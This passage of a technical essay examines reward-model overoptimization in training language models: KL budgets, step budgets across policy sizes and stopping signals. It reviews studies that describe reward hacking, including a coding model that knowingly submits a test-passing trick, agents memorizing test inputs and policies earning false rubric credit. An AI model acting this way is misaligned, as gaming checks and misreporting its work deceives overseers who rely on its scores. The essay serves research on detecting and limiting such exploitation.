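and more optimization would always help a little. Since the measured curves do turn down, something else must be going on, and Gao and colleagues mostly blame outputs unlike those on which the proxy was trained. How quickly an optimizer gets to such outputs, and which ones it finds, is the sort of thing that can differ between methods at equal proxy score.

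A proxy-score budget also has practical problems. Reward models have no natural zero, and Gao and colleagues had to recentre and rescale the scores before comparing proxies. A limit of 1.5 on one reward model can't be used to decide where to stop on another. A budget based on the average score also ignores how the scores are distributed. An average of 1 may mean every answer scores 1, or one answer in ten scores 10 and the rest score 0.

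### What a KL penalty changes

In an experiment by Gao and colleagues with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, a given KL corresponded to the same gold reward with or without a KL penalty, but a given proxy score did not. They found that the penalty acts much like early stopping, because under a strong penalty KL and gold reward both levelled off at a point on the same gold-against-KL curve that the unpenalized run had followed.

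The penalized and early-stopped policies were different, though the gold model happened to rate them equally. At equal KL, the penalized runs had higher proxy scores. In terms of the identity above, the penalty reduced the wasted KL, and the saved KL went toward raising the proxy score, with no measurable benefit to the gold reward.

One possible reason is that a penalized run takes many more steps to reach the same KL, and the extra steps may exploit the proxy's errors. The overlap between the gold-reward curves may also be sensitive to hyperparameters, and it can't be a general law. If the proxy were nearly perfect, a run with a higher proxy score at the same KL would also have a higher gold reward, and the curves would separate.

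Taken at face value, the result means that a penalized run reaches its peak at a higher proxy score than an unpenalized one. A proxy-score limit chosen for the unpenalized run would therefore stop the penalized run too early, but the only harm would be some lost benefit. Using the penalized run's limit for the unpenalized run would let it go past its peak.

Even without an explicit penalty, PPO's objective discourages large departures from a recent version of the policy, which also slows the growth of KL from the original policy. This implicit restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, and Gao and colleagues say they don't know why.

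### Same loss, different data

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used KL as a common budget for different algorithms, which Gao and colleagues had warned against. Both of its algorithms use the same loss function, IPO (identity preference optimization). IPO takes pairs of answers in which one is preferred, and trains the policy until the log density ratio of the preferred answer exceeds that of the other by a set margin. In the online version, the policy being trained writes the answers and a proxy preference model picks the better one. In the offline version, the pairs come from a fixed dataset.

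The experiments covered four human preference datasets: summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. A preference model with 11 billion parameters was the gold standard, and the policies and proxies had 770 million. On every dataset, and for both algorithms, the win rate against a fixed baseline rose with KL and then fell. Online training generally had a higher win rate at a given KL. Its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets, by a wider margin on summarization and helpfulness than on the other two.

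I think the warning of Gao and colleagues does little to weaken this comparison. Tang and colleagues ask which algorithm gains more per nat, which doesn't require a nat to be the same amount of optimization for both. If anything, the handling of hyperparameters favours the offline algorithm, because its curve pools a sweep over learning rates, regularization strengths and training lengths, while the online curve comes from one fixed configuration. But the proxies also differ. The offline algorithm learns directly from pairs that the gold model labelled, and the online one learns from a preference model trained on those pairs, so part of the gap between the curves might come from the proxy rather than the optimizer.

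A follow-up experiment makes that explanation less likely. The team saved all the data from an online run, including the proxy's labels, and trained offline on it. Training in the original order necessarily reproduces the online run. When the team shuffled the order but kept the same answers, labels and loss, the policies were mostly little better than those trained on the ordinary offline dataset, although on the chat dataset they came much closer to the online result. Changing only the order of the training data can therefore change a policy's quality at a given KL.

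The loss function may explain why. It controls the margin between two given answers, and both can become less likely while the margin grows. Tang and colleagues found that the preferred answers in the dataset did become less likely during training, most clearly in the offline runs. The lost probability has to go to other answers, which offline training doesn't score. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) similarly hypothesizes that offline algorithms overoptimize more easily because they regularize the policy only on data that the policy didn't generate. On either account, some of the KL divergence in offline training comes from changes that the loss doesn't measure.

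### Which prompts the KL covers

Evolution strategies are about as different from gradient-based training as any current method for training language models. At each step, the algorithm makes copies of the model (30 in these studies), adds random noise to all the weights of each copy, scores the copies, and moves the original model's weights towards the noise patterns that scored well.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan et al., 2025) compared evolution strategies with GRPO on an easily exploited proxy. Each method trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give concise answers, with a reward that depended only on how close the answer's length was to a reference answer's. Evolution strategies reached an average reward of 0.919 at a KL divergence of 0.81 nats, while GRPO with a moderate KL penalty reached 0.911 at 1.59 nats. With a weak penalty or none, models trained with GRPO sometimes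 learned to produce short strings of nonsense symbols. Models trained with evolution strategies never did this, even without a KL penalty.

That looks like a case where the same number of nats is safe for one optimizer and unsafe for another, but the data don't quite establish it. The GRPO averages leave out the runs that found the exploit, so they don't show how many nats the exploit took. Each setting had only four runs, and the KL of the GRPO runs varied a lot (1.59 with a standard deviation of 0.81 in the setting above). Quality also wasn't measured independently during the runs. Since Qiu and colleagues estimate KL token by token, their nats may not be on the same scale as those of Gao and colleagues, who measure KL over whole answers.

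A later comparison found a more basic difficulty, which is that KL measured on the training task can miss large changes on other tasks. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks in turn, with no KL penalty for either method. After the first task, an arithmetic puzzle, evolution strategies had moved the policy 0.21 nats on that task and GRPO had moved it 0.38, with similar accuracy. But when the model then trained on mathematics, its behaviour on chemistry questions shifted by 0.62 nats under evolution strategies and by 0.01 under GRPO. By the end, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had dropped from 77.5% to 73.8% under evolution strategies and had risen slightly under GRPO.

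KL is measured as an average over a set of prompts, usually the training prompts. GRPO mostly changed the model's behavior on those prompts, while evolution strategies changed it on all kinds of prompts. A KL budget measured only on the training prompts would have missed this off-task drift. The size of the effect is uncertain because the drift varied greatly between the three random seeds, but greater off-task drift is consistent with how evolution strategies work. Most of the random noise they add to the weights is unrelated to the task, so the weights also change in directions that the reward doesn't control.

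Measuring distance in weights instead wouldn't help. After the first task, evolution strategies had moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO had, but reached about the same accuracy with a smaller KL on the task.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also found heavy side effects, in a smaller model. Performance on the trained task levelled off after about 200 iterations, while accuracy on an unrelated test of common sense kept falling, to roughly 10% below its best value. GRPO showed no such decline, though its setup included a KL penalty. The decline is forgetting, not exploitation of a proxy, so it isn't evidence about where the gold reward peaks. It does show that a claim of "the same KL" must specify the prompts on which KL is measured.

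### Budgets for prompts

Many developers now improve a system without changing its weights, by letting an algorithm rewrite the prompt and keep the edits that raise the score. The natural budget for this method is a limit on the number of edits, tokens or examples.

Such optimizers exploit proxies too. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which an automated judge checked whether the model's explanations matched reference explanations. One prompt edit raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by making the model use vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the model's precision in identifying actual defects didn't change.

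Wahi distinguishes limits on the artifact, such as an edit count, from limits on behaviour, such as KL. Neither limit implies the other, because a one-line instruction can change behaviour completely and a long addition may barely change it. He illustrates this with a made-up model that has five possible outputs and whose prompt is represented by a single number t between −2 and 2. If the proxy overrates two rare outputs, the prompt that scores highest on the proxy is t = 2, and the true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.60. If it overrates the most common output instead, the highest-scoring prompt is t = −2, and the true reward drops to 0.04.

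Both prompts use up the same edit budget, but the KL calculated from his numbers is about 1.22 nats for the helpful prompt and 0.44 for the harmful one.

Another of his examples shows the same for KL alone. Three outputs start out equally likely and all have a true reward of zero, but the proxy gives one of them a score of 1. One class of policies can move up to 0.280 nats from the start, but only by shifting probability away from the overrated output. Another class can move only 0.013 nats, towards that output, yet it can produce the larger overestimate, 0.40 against 0.33. Only the score's accuracy can get worse in this example, since the true reward is always zero, but it still rules out ranking methods by how far they can move.

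Text limits are still useful because developers can't compute KL for many hosted models, and anyone can read a prompt to check whether it contains pasted-in answers. But a limit on edits per round doesn't cap the total number of edits, and one edit may replace a whole block of text.

Many systems combine optimization methods, and their KL budgets can't simply be added. Suppose an exploit has a probability of 0.01% under the original prompt, and an optimized prompt raises this to 1%. If we count only whether the exploit occurs, the KL divergence is 0.04 nats. The system then draws 100 answers with the new prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which is the exploit whenever it appears. This raises the exploit's probability to 63%, which is 2.3 nats from the new prompt but 5.2 nats from the original, more than twice the sum of the two steps. The total also exceeds the 3.6 nats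 that the best-of-n formula gives for n = 100, because that formula measures divergence from the policy that supplies the draws. With the original prompt, the same 100 draws would have raised the exploit's probability to only 1%.

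## Do larger or more capable policies exploit a proxy sooner?

The trained model is part of the optimizer, so a team that keeps the algorithm but swaps in a larger model has a new optimizer. Teams have a practical reason to reuse a small model's budget on a larger one, since calibration runs take much less compute on the small model. Published results differ on whether the budget still works. In some experiments larger policies exploit the proxy sooner, in others size makes no clear difference, and in others the stronger models exploit it less. The results differ partly because the experiments measured different things: true reward after full training, the KL at the peak, the step at the peak, or true performance among models that all satisfy the proxy.

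### True reward after full training

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing, and the Atari game Riverraid. They kept each proxy and its environment fixed and used reinforcement learning to train policies with networks of different sizes, which varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. Larger networks tended to score higher on the proxy. On five of the nine proxies they scored lower on the true reward, and on four of those five the drop was abrupt.

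In one traffic task, the policy controls a self-driving car that has to merge onto a highway. The true objective includes short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks merge and slow the other cars a little. Networks above a certain size park the car on the ramp instead. The many cars already on the highway then never have to brake, so average speed goes up, but the parked car's occupants never reach their destination.

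"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" also varied capabilities other than model size. When the traffic policy could choose its acceleration more precisely, the proxy score stayed about the same and the true reward fell. Better infection data had a similar but weaker effect in the COVID task. A limit on the proxy score wouldn't have caught either drop in true reward.

These results compare finished policies, so they don't show when each policy's true reward peaked. A large policy that ends up worse may have peaked sooner than the small one, or it may have found an exploit that the small one never finds. The second possibility is worse for calibration, because the small policy's true reward may never fall, which would make every step budget look safe.

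True reward can peak during training even when larger networks don't get less of it. Neither Atari proxy led to lower true reward in larger networks. Yet when Pan and colleagues trained an Atari agent for longer on a proxy that underpenalized jerky movement, the true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether the problem can be detected from a policy's distance to a trusted one. The trusted policy was a small or medium network with acceptable behaviour, and their detectors scored other policies by how differently they acted in the same situations. One detector used the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded relative of KL. Given one bad and one acceptable policy, it identified the bad one 89% of the time on one traffic task, 53% on another and 45% on the COVID task, compared with 50% for guessing. Each of the three detectors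 they reported fell below 60% on at least one task. These percentages are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies, but bad policies were clearly not always farther from the trusted one than acceptable policies were.

### KL at the peak

Gao and colleagues got a more reassuring result with language models. They optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. They repeated the reinforcement learning runs with a 3-billion-parameter proxy and got similar results.

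The larger policy was expected to peak at a smaller KL, or to gain more from the same number of steps. But after the same number of steps, the 6-billion-parameter policy had diverged less from its starting point, measured by KL. If both policies peak at the same KL, the larger one therefore peaks at a later step. A step budget taken from the small policy would then stop the large one before its peak, which is a harmless mistake.

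Gao and colleagues hypothesize that the larger and smaller policies reach similar KL and gold reward because they start out similar. The optimal policy reweights the starting policy's outputs by their proxy reward, so policy size enters its formula only through the starting policy. Both starting policies had been fine-tuned to imitate the same human demonstrations, and the larger model may just imitate them more accurately. Reweighting two similar policies by the same proxy gives similar results.

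The hypothesis is plausible but incomplete. It describes the most efficient policy at each KL, but much of PPO's KL comes from changes that don't raise the proxy score. The measured peaks would line up only if this extra KL were also similar at both sizes. The formula also doesn't imply that the peaks coincide if the larger model often produces a kind of exploit that the smaller one almost never does.

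Gao and colleagues call their comparison of two policy sizes a brief exploration, and it can't reveal a trend that is weak or sets in later. They also didn't expect their models to be capable of adversarial strategies, in which the policy actively manipulates the proxy. They warn that their scaling laws may break down once models are capable of such strategies.

A study of more model sizes seems to show the opposite of the expected trend. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used three direct alignment algorithms, which update the policy from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They ran each algorithm, DPO (direct preference optimization), IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of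 KL regularization, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately and reached much higher KL under the same regularization. The largest was less prone to overoptimization, and with IPO it showed little or none.

This doesn't show that larger policies exploit a *given* proxy less, because the proxy changed with the policy. In DPO, the trained policy implicitly defines its own reward,

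$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

up to a term that depends only on the prompt x. A 1-billion-parameter policy therefore comes with a 1-billion-parameter reward model. Gao and colleagues had already found that larger proxies suffer less overoptimization at a fixed policy size, and that alone could produce the pattern. Rafailov and colleagues also found that answer length explained much more of the implicit reward in the smallest model than in the larger two, which looks like a weakness of the reward model.

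Their result does matter for anyone who sets a limit through the penalty coefficient β. With the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much farther than the 6.9-billion-parameter model, so a β chosen on the larger model would have been too loose for the smaller one.

### The step at the peak

The clearest case of a larger policy going wrong sooner comes from creative writing. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained Qwen3 policies of four sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, against language-model judges. They used online DPO, in which the current policy writes two stories per prompt at each update, the judge picks the better one, and the policy shifts towards it. In the comparison of policy sizes, the judge always had 4 billion parameters.

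The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter model called Gold, trained to predict which of two Reddit stories got more votes. Gold compared stories from policy snapshots taken every 10 steps, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison.

The experiments used two kinds of judge, a Thinking judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict and an Answer-Only judge that gives just the verdict. With the Thinking judge, the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter policies reached their best Gold rating near the end of the recorded window of about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. The largest policy also had the highest peak, so it was the best one to train, but its early peak made it the easiest to train for too long. Anyone who set the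 step budget from the 4-billion-parameter policy's peak would have trained the 8-billion-parameter policy for about 190 steps past its own.

This early decline didn't appear with the Answer-Only judge. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 420 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at step 450. Both steps are so close to the end of the window that the true peaks could come later.

The cause is unclear because the two kinds of judge differ in more than output format. The team trained the Thinking judges by reinforcement learning and the Answer-Only judges by supervised fine-tuning. The Thinking judges agreed with Gold more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, at every size tested, so anyone choosing by a standard accuracy test would have picked the kind of judge under which the large policy declined early. Gold is itself an Answer-Only model from the same family, and may favor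 the same kinds of stories as the Answer-Only judges. When a different Qwen3 model compared the best stories from training against each kind of judge, it preferred the Answer-Only ones in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

Each condition also had only one run, and the ratings are noisy. Between steps 450 and 460, one policy's rating rose by 128 points and another's fell by 76, so the peak steps of 130 and 320 are approximate. But the decline can be much larger than this noise. When the policy and the Thinking judge both had 4 billion parameters, the Gold rating fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while the judge's rating of the policy kept rising. By the Elo formula, Gold would prefer the step-320 policy's story to the step-460 policy's about 85% of the time.

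The peak also depended on the judge's size. With an 8-billion-parameter Thinking judge, the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 460 instead of around 320. But a policy larger than its judge does not always peak earlier. Gao and colleagues compared a 6-billion-parameter policy with a smaller one against a 3-billion-parameter proxy, and they reported no earlier peak for the larger policy, even though it was twice the proxy's size.

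Raychev and colleagues say larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they decline to infer this mechanism from the curves or to conclude that extra policy capacity is itself harmful.

A second experiment with a fixed proxy found no such ordering. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. A weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, marked each criterion as met or not, and the weighted share of met criteria was the proxy reward. The prompts, the verifier and the hyperparameters of the training algorithm (GRPO) were the same at all three sizes. A panel of three stronger models applied the same rubrics to supply the gold reward.

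Every 25 steps, the team measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. This share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at every policy size. The larger policies wrote better answers by the panel's standard, but their share of false credit among new gains grew about as much as the smaller policies' share did.

The gold reward peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy, step 200 for the 14-billion and step 400 for the 32-billion. Step 400 was the last checkpoint for the 32-billion-parameter policy, so its reward may not have peaked yet. The table shows what would happen if the smaller policy's budget were reused in each setting.

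| Proxy | Budget read off | Reused for | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking judge (Raychev and colleagues) | 4B policy, step 320 | 8B policy, peak near 130 | 190 steps too late |
| Answer-Only judge (Raychev and colleagues) | 4B policy, step 420 | 8B policy, peak at 450 | 30 steps too early |
| Weak rubric verifier (Mahmoud and colleagues) | 7B policy, step 250 | 14B policy, peak at 200 | 50 steps too late |
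| Weak rubric verifier (Mahmoud and colleagues) | 7B policy, step 250 | 32B policy, peak at 400 or later | at least 150 steps too early |

Every entry comes from single runs, and the SimHack experiments showed that even runs with identical recipes can start hacking at quite different times. Errors of 30 or 50 steps could easily be chance. The 190-step error is harder to attribute to chance, because the budget is about two and a half times the larger policy's peak.

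### Can KL reconcile the results?

If a larger policy moved away from its initial policy faster, it could peak at an earlier step but at the same KL. The Thinking-judge result would then be consistent with what Gao and colleagues found, and a KL budget would transfer between policy sizes even though a step budget would not.

The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at step 320. If KL grows with the square of the step count in online DPO, as it roughly did in PPO, the larger policy would need about (320/130)² ≈ 6 times the KL of the smaller one at the same step for both peaks to fall at the same KL. Gao and colleagues instead saw less KL for the larger policy. Their algorithm and models were different, so a sixfold difference isn't ruled out, but nothing in their data suggests it.

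We can't answer this question from the KL values of the creative-writing runs. Raychev and colleagues kept only exported values, which were smoothed for some runs and processed for others in ways they couldn't fully reconstruct. Some values are negative, which a true KL can't be. They publish the plots but decline to infer a safe KL threshold from them. In a separate set of runs with an Answer-Only judge, weaker regularization led to higher KL and higher Gold ratings, so those runs don't identify a threshold either.

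The main evidence that a KL budget transfers across policy sizes is therefore the comparison by Gao and colleagues, which covers only two sizes. The evidence that step budgets transfer is weaker. Gao and colleagues' results imply that the larger policy peaked later, but it peaked much earlier under the Thinking judge, and the order was inconsistent under the rubric verifier. Distinguishing steps from KL resolves the contradiction between these findings, but it doesn't provide a rule for adjusting a step budget to a larger model.

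The size of the loss after the peak also varies. In the rubric experiment, the checkpoint with the highest verifier score came near the end of training, and choosing it lost only 0.45% to 1.81% of the gold reward, depending on policy size. By that measure, a budget that missed the peak by 50 steps would have done little harm. On HealthBench, however, an external medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the 7-billion-parameter policy lost a quarter of its gain between step 200 and step 450. The 300-point Elo drop in the creative-writing run was also a large loss. Two policies can peak at the same step and lose very different amounts afterward, so a team that wants to know how much reward it would lose by using a budget taken from another policy needs the new policy's gold reward at that budget as well as the location of its peak.

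### Stronger coding agents at equal proxy scores

In coding, stronger models seem to exploit less. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests combined the same features, as real use would. In a database task, for example, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, and the hidden tests do both in one query. *SpecBench* measures exploitation as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

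Nearly all the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, passed more of the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden pass rates was smaller, but no model's gap reached zero.

This comparison is between models with almost equal proxy scores, unlike the comparisons by step or KL. It shows that a stronger model can satisfy the same proxy with better work. It doesn't show how much optimization either model can undergo before its true performance falls, because Zhao and colleagues tested finished models that wrote and revised code, without training them on the tasks.

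The gap also mixes exploitation with inability. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs, which is plainly an exploit. But an agent that builds every feature honestly and then fails to make them work together also gets a positive gap, and weaker models will do this more often. The gap may therefore shrink with capability partly because stronger models program better.

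Extra optimization at test time did not reliably close the gap. The agents revised their code over many steps under three search strategies. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the worst gaps often grew with more steps. The best strategy also depended on the agent. With AIDE, a tree search that branches from the best candidate so far, OpenAI's Codex got its highest hidden-test score, but the open-source agent OpenCode had its largest gap. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points under all three strategies. A search method that limits exploitation for one agent may therefore not limit it for another.

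Stronger agents also tend to get longer tasks, and the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. A team that upgrades its agent and then gives it bigger projects could see more exploitation overall, even if the new agent exploits less on any given project.

### Why capability can push either way

The log-odds model used earlier for step budgets suggests why the direction varies. In that model, an exploit takes over sooner if it is more common at the start or has a larger advantage on the proxy. Making the policy more capable can raise one of these quantities while lowering the other.

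When a correct solution gets the same reward as a hack, as in the LeetCode experiments, a policy gains less from hacking the more problems it can solve honestly. If a small policy solves 40% of the problems honestly and a larger one solves 80%, the hack's advantage is 0.6 for the small policy and 0.2 for the larger one. If both start out hacking 0.01% of the time, the larger policy takes three times as long to reach 50%. To get there before the small policy, it would have to start out hacking more than about 4% of the time.

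A proxy without a ceiling gives no such protection. A judge that compares two stories must always pick one, so if it overrates a stylistic trick, the trick helps win comparisons between excellent stories as well as between poor ones. A policy that learns the trick faster will go wrong sooner, however well it writes otherwise. This may partly explain why the largest policy declined early in the creative-writing experiment, though no one has tested this.

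It also matters whether the exploit takes skill. In the main rubric experiments, which used 7-billion-parameter policies, most of the false credit went to answers that met one half of a two-part criterion, only implied what they were supposed to state, or stayed roughly on topic. A small model can do all of this as easily as a large one, which would explain why false credit grew at about the same rate at all three sizes. In the traffic simulation, by contrast, only the larger networks ended up with the parked-car strategy.

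Some exploits require the policy to model the evaluator. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) started from the observation that larger models trained on proxy rewards began to reason explicitly about the proxy and how to satisfy it. They call the underlying capability PRIME and divide it into three components: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the evaluator will accept it, and finding ways to get it accepted without solving the task. They trained seven open models, including Qwen2.5-Coder models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, against a programming test harness with three loopholes.

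One loophole lets a program return an object that compares equal to anything. In one example, the model at training step 20 actually sorts a list. At step 40 it uses the loophole and treats the result as correct. At step 140 it writes that the trick doesn't solve the problem but will pass the tests, and that it will submit the trick anyway. This is close to the adversarial behaviour that Gao and colleagues didn't expect from their models, and it is a concrete reason not to extend their result from two policy sizes to much more capable policies.

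In one of these runs, the pass rate on the full tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 0.86. A single run can't show whether a larger model would peak sooner. Beigi and colleagues also found that PRIME rises before hacking becomes frequent, and that it predicts later hacking better than the current hacking rate does. Among policies with equally little visible hacking, those with higher PRIME scores later hacked more.

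When the team switched from the flawed reward to the correct one, hacking subsided, but the model could still explain the loopholes when asked, and it quickly resumed hacking when the team restored the flawed reward. A budget calibrated on a fresh model may therefore be much too long for one that has already had a similar run, even if the two models are the same size and neither is visibly hacking at the start.

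### A stopping signal from the run itself

Since a step budget from a smaller policy may be wrong in either direction, a stopping signal that comes from the run itself would be useful. Mahmoud and colleagues propose one, the self-internalization gap. Their reason for it is that having three frontier models grade every checkpoint is expensive, and that many deployment settings don't allow it. At each checkpoint, the policy answers a question with the rubric placed in its prompt, which shows it what a good answer should contain. The team then computes how likely the same policy would have been to write that answer without the rubric:

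$$\Delta_t = \operatorname{mean}\left[\ell_{\text{without rubric}}(y) - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}(y)\right]$$

Here y is an answer written with the rubric in view, and ℓ is its average log-probability per token. The mean is taken over 300 questions with 10 answers each. Up to the adjustment for length, −Δ estimates the KL divergence between the current policy and the same policy given a more informative prompt. A KL budget instead limits divergence from the starting policy.

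The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy's ordinary answers, written without the rubric, become more like the ones it writes with the rubric. When training starts to reward false credit, the ordinary answers should stop getting closer to the rubric-guided ones. The method needs the rubric-guided answers to stay good during training, and they did. For the 7-billion-parameter medical policy, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout, far above the policy's ordinary answers.

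The signal peaked close to the gold reward at all three sizes:

| Policy size | Gold reward peaks | Signal peaks | Gold reward given up by stopping at the signal's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | step 250 | step 250 | none |
| 14B | step 200 | step 200 | none |
| 32B | step 400 (last checkpoint) | step 325 | up to 0.13% |

This is a good result, and it needs no calibration on another model. Missing the gold peak by 75 steps hardly mattered at 32 billion parameters, but that is partly luck, because the gold curve was so flat there. In the four main runs, which used the 7-billion-parameter policy on medical or science questions with a weak or a strong verifier, the two peaks were up to 100 steps apart. Each configuration was run once. To find the signal's highest point, a team also has to train past it, watch the signal fall, and go back to a saved checkpoint.

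A more basic limitation is that the signal depends on the rubric. It can show that the policy has stopped learning what the rubric rewards, but not that the rubric rewards the wrong things. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics was on criteria that reward an answer for including something, and under 9% was on criteria that require it to be correct or to leave something out. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore had the panel compare the final medical policy, trained with the strong verifier, with the model it started from. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%, mainly because the trained policy's answers were longer, less relevant and less accurate. The self-internalization gap kept improving until the end of that run.

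## How much exploitation can fit inside a small KL divergence?

Gao and colleagues warn that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot within a small KL budget. To put numbers on this, suppose the reference policy produces an exploit once in a million outputs, and the proxy gives it the highest score. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats from the reference policy. It picks the exploit whenever it appears among the thousand draws, which happens about 0.1% of the time.

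Now take a policy that spends the same 5.9 nats on the exploit alone. It raises the exploit's probability from p to ε and scales every other output down by the same factor. The density ratio is then ε/p for the exploit and (1 − ε)/(1 − p) for everything else. Averaging the logarithms over the policy's own outputs gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \varepsilon \log\frac{\varepsilon}{p} + (1-\varepsilon)\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-p}$$

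Setting this to 5.9 with p = 0.000001 gives ε ≈ 0.48. This policy has the same KL as best-of-1,000 but uses the exploit nearly 500 times as often. No policy within 5.9 nats can use it more, because changing the relative probabilities of the other outputs would only increase the KL.

| KL spent on the exploit alone | How often the policy uses it |
|---|---|
| 0.0059 nats | 0.1% |
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% |
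| 1 nat | 9.5% |
| 5.9 nats | 48% |
| 13.8 nats | always |

An exploit rate of 0.1% therefore requires only a thousandth of the KL divergence that best-of-1,000 produces. The rest of that divergence comes from favoring ordinary answers that the proxy ranks higher.

Making the exploit rarer at the start helps much less than one might expect. If the reference policy produced it once in a billion outputs, best-of-1,000 would use it a thousand times less often, but the concentrated policy would still use it 32% of the time. (A limit of 1,000 on the density ratio would scale the exploit rate down in proportion.)

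A proxy-maximizing optimizer comes closer to this worst case the further the exploit's score is above the others. Suppose the other scores are normally distributed. At 5.9 nats, the policy with the highest average proxy score uses the exploit about 6.5% of the time if the exploit scores 5 standard deviations above the mean, and about 40% of the time if it scores 8 above. Best-of-1,000 uses the exploit 0.1% of the time in both cases, because it selects only by rank.

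In the first case, the optimal policy scores only 7% higher on the proxy, on average, than best-of-1,000, but uses the exploit 65 times as often. A modest gain in optimizer strength, measured as proxy score per nat, can come with a very large increase in exploitation.

### When the proxy's errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how well a KL limit can control exploits with outlying scores. They write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error and ask how quickly extreme values become rare under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a, and light-tailed otherwise.

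They proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy can reach any average proxy reward, however high, within any KL budget, however small. The proof uses a concentrated policy like the one above. Let F(t) be the reference policy's probability of scoring above t. The new policy raises this probability to c/t, for some constant c, without changing the relative probabilities of the outputs above t. Each of those outputs scores more than t, so the average reward rises by roughly c or more. The cost is about

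$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{F(t)}$$

When the tail is heavy, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t increases while the gain stays at least c.

For example, suppose scores start at 1 and the probability of exceeding t is t⁻³. Raising the probability of scores above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand increases the average from 1.5 to about 16.5, with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. With an exponential distribution, which is light-tailed, raising the average by 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 12 nats.

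The high-scoring outputs may owe their scores entirely to error. The policy can then collect an enormous proxy reward and have no more true utility than the reference policy, which is what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

Getting no more true utility than the reference policy is a lost benefit rather than a harm. If true utility is light-tailed in both directions, a very small KL divergence keeps its average close to the reference policy's. But if the reference policy causes very rare disasters whose size is heavy-tailed, the same theorem applies to losses, and a policy with almost no KL divergence can have an arbitrarily bad average. In the discussion under *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum version of the work, the author notes more generally that KL divergence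 puts essentially no restriction on the average of anything heavy-tailed.

Light tails give a much better result, but only with a further assumption. Kwa and colleagues proved that if true utility and error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and true utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's true utility without limit. They think real reward models probably violate independence, and it isn't enough for the error to average zero at every level of utility. In their counterexample, true utility is normally distributed, and the proxy makes large errors only on outputs whose utility lies between −1 and 1. Selecting for very high proxy scores then selects mediocre outputs with large errors. (They give the limit of true utility as 0. It should be 1, because higher utility within that range still helps an output reach the threshold, but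 either way it stops improving.)

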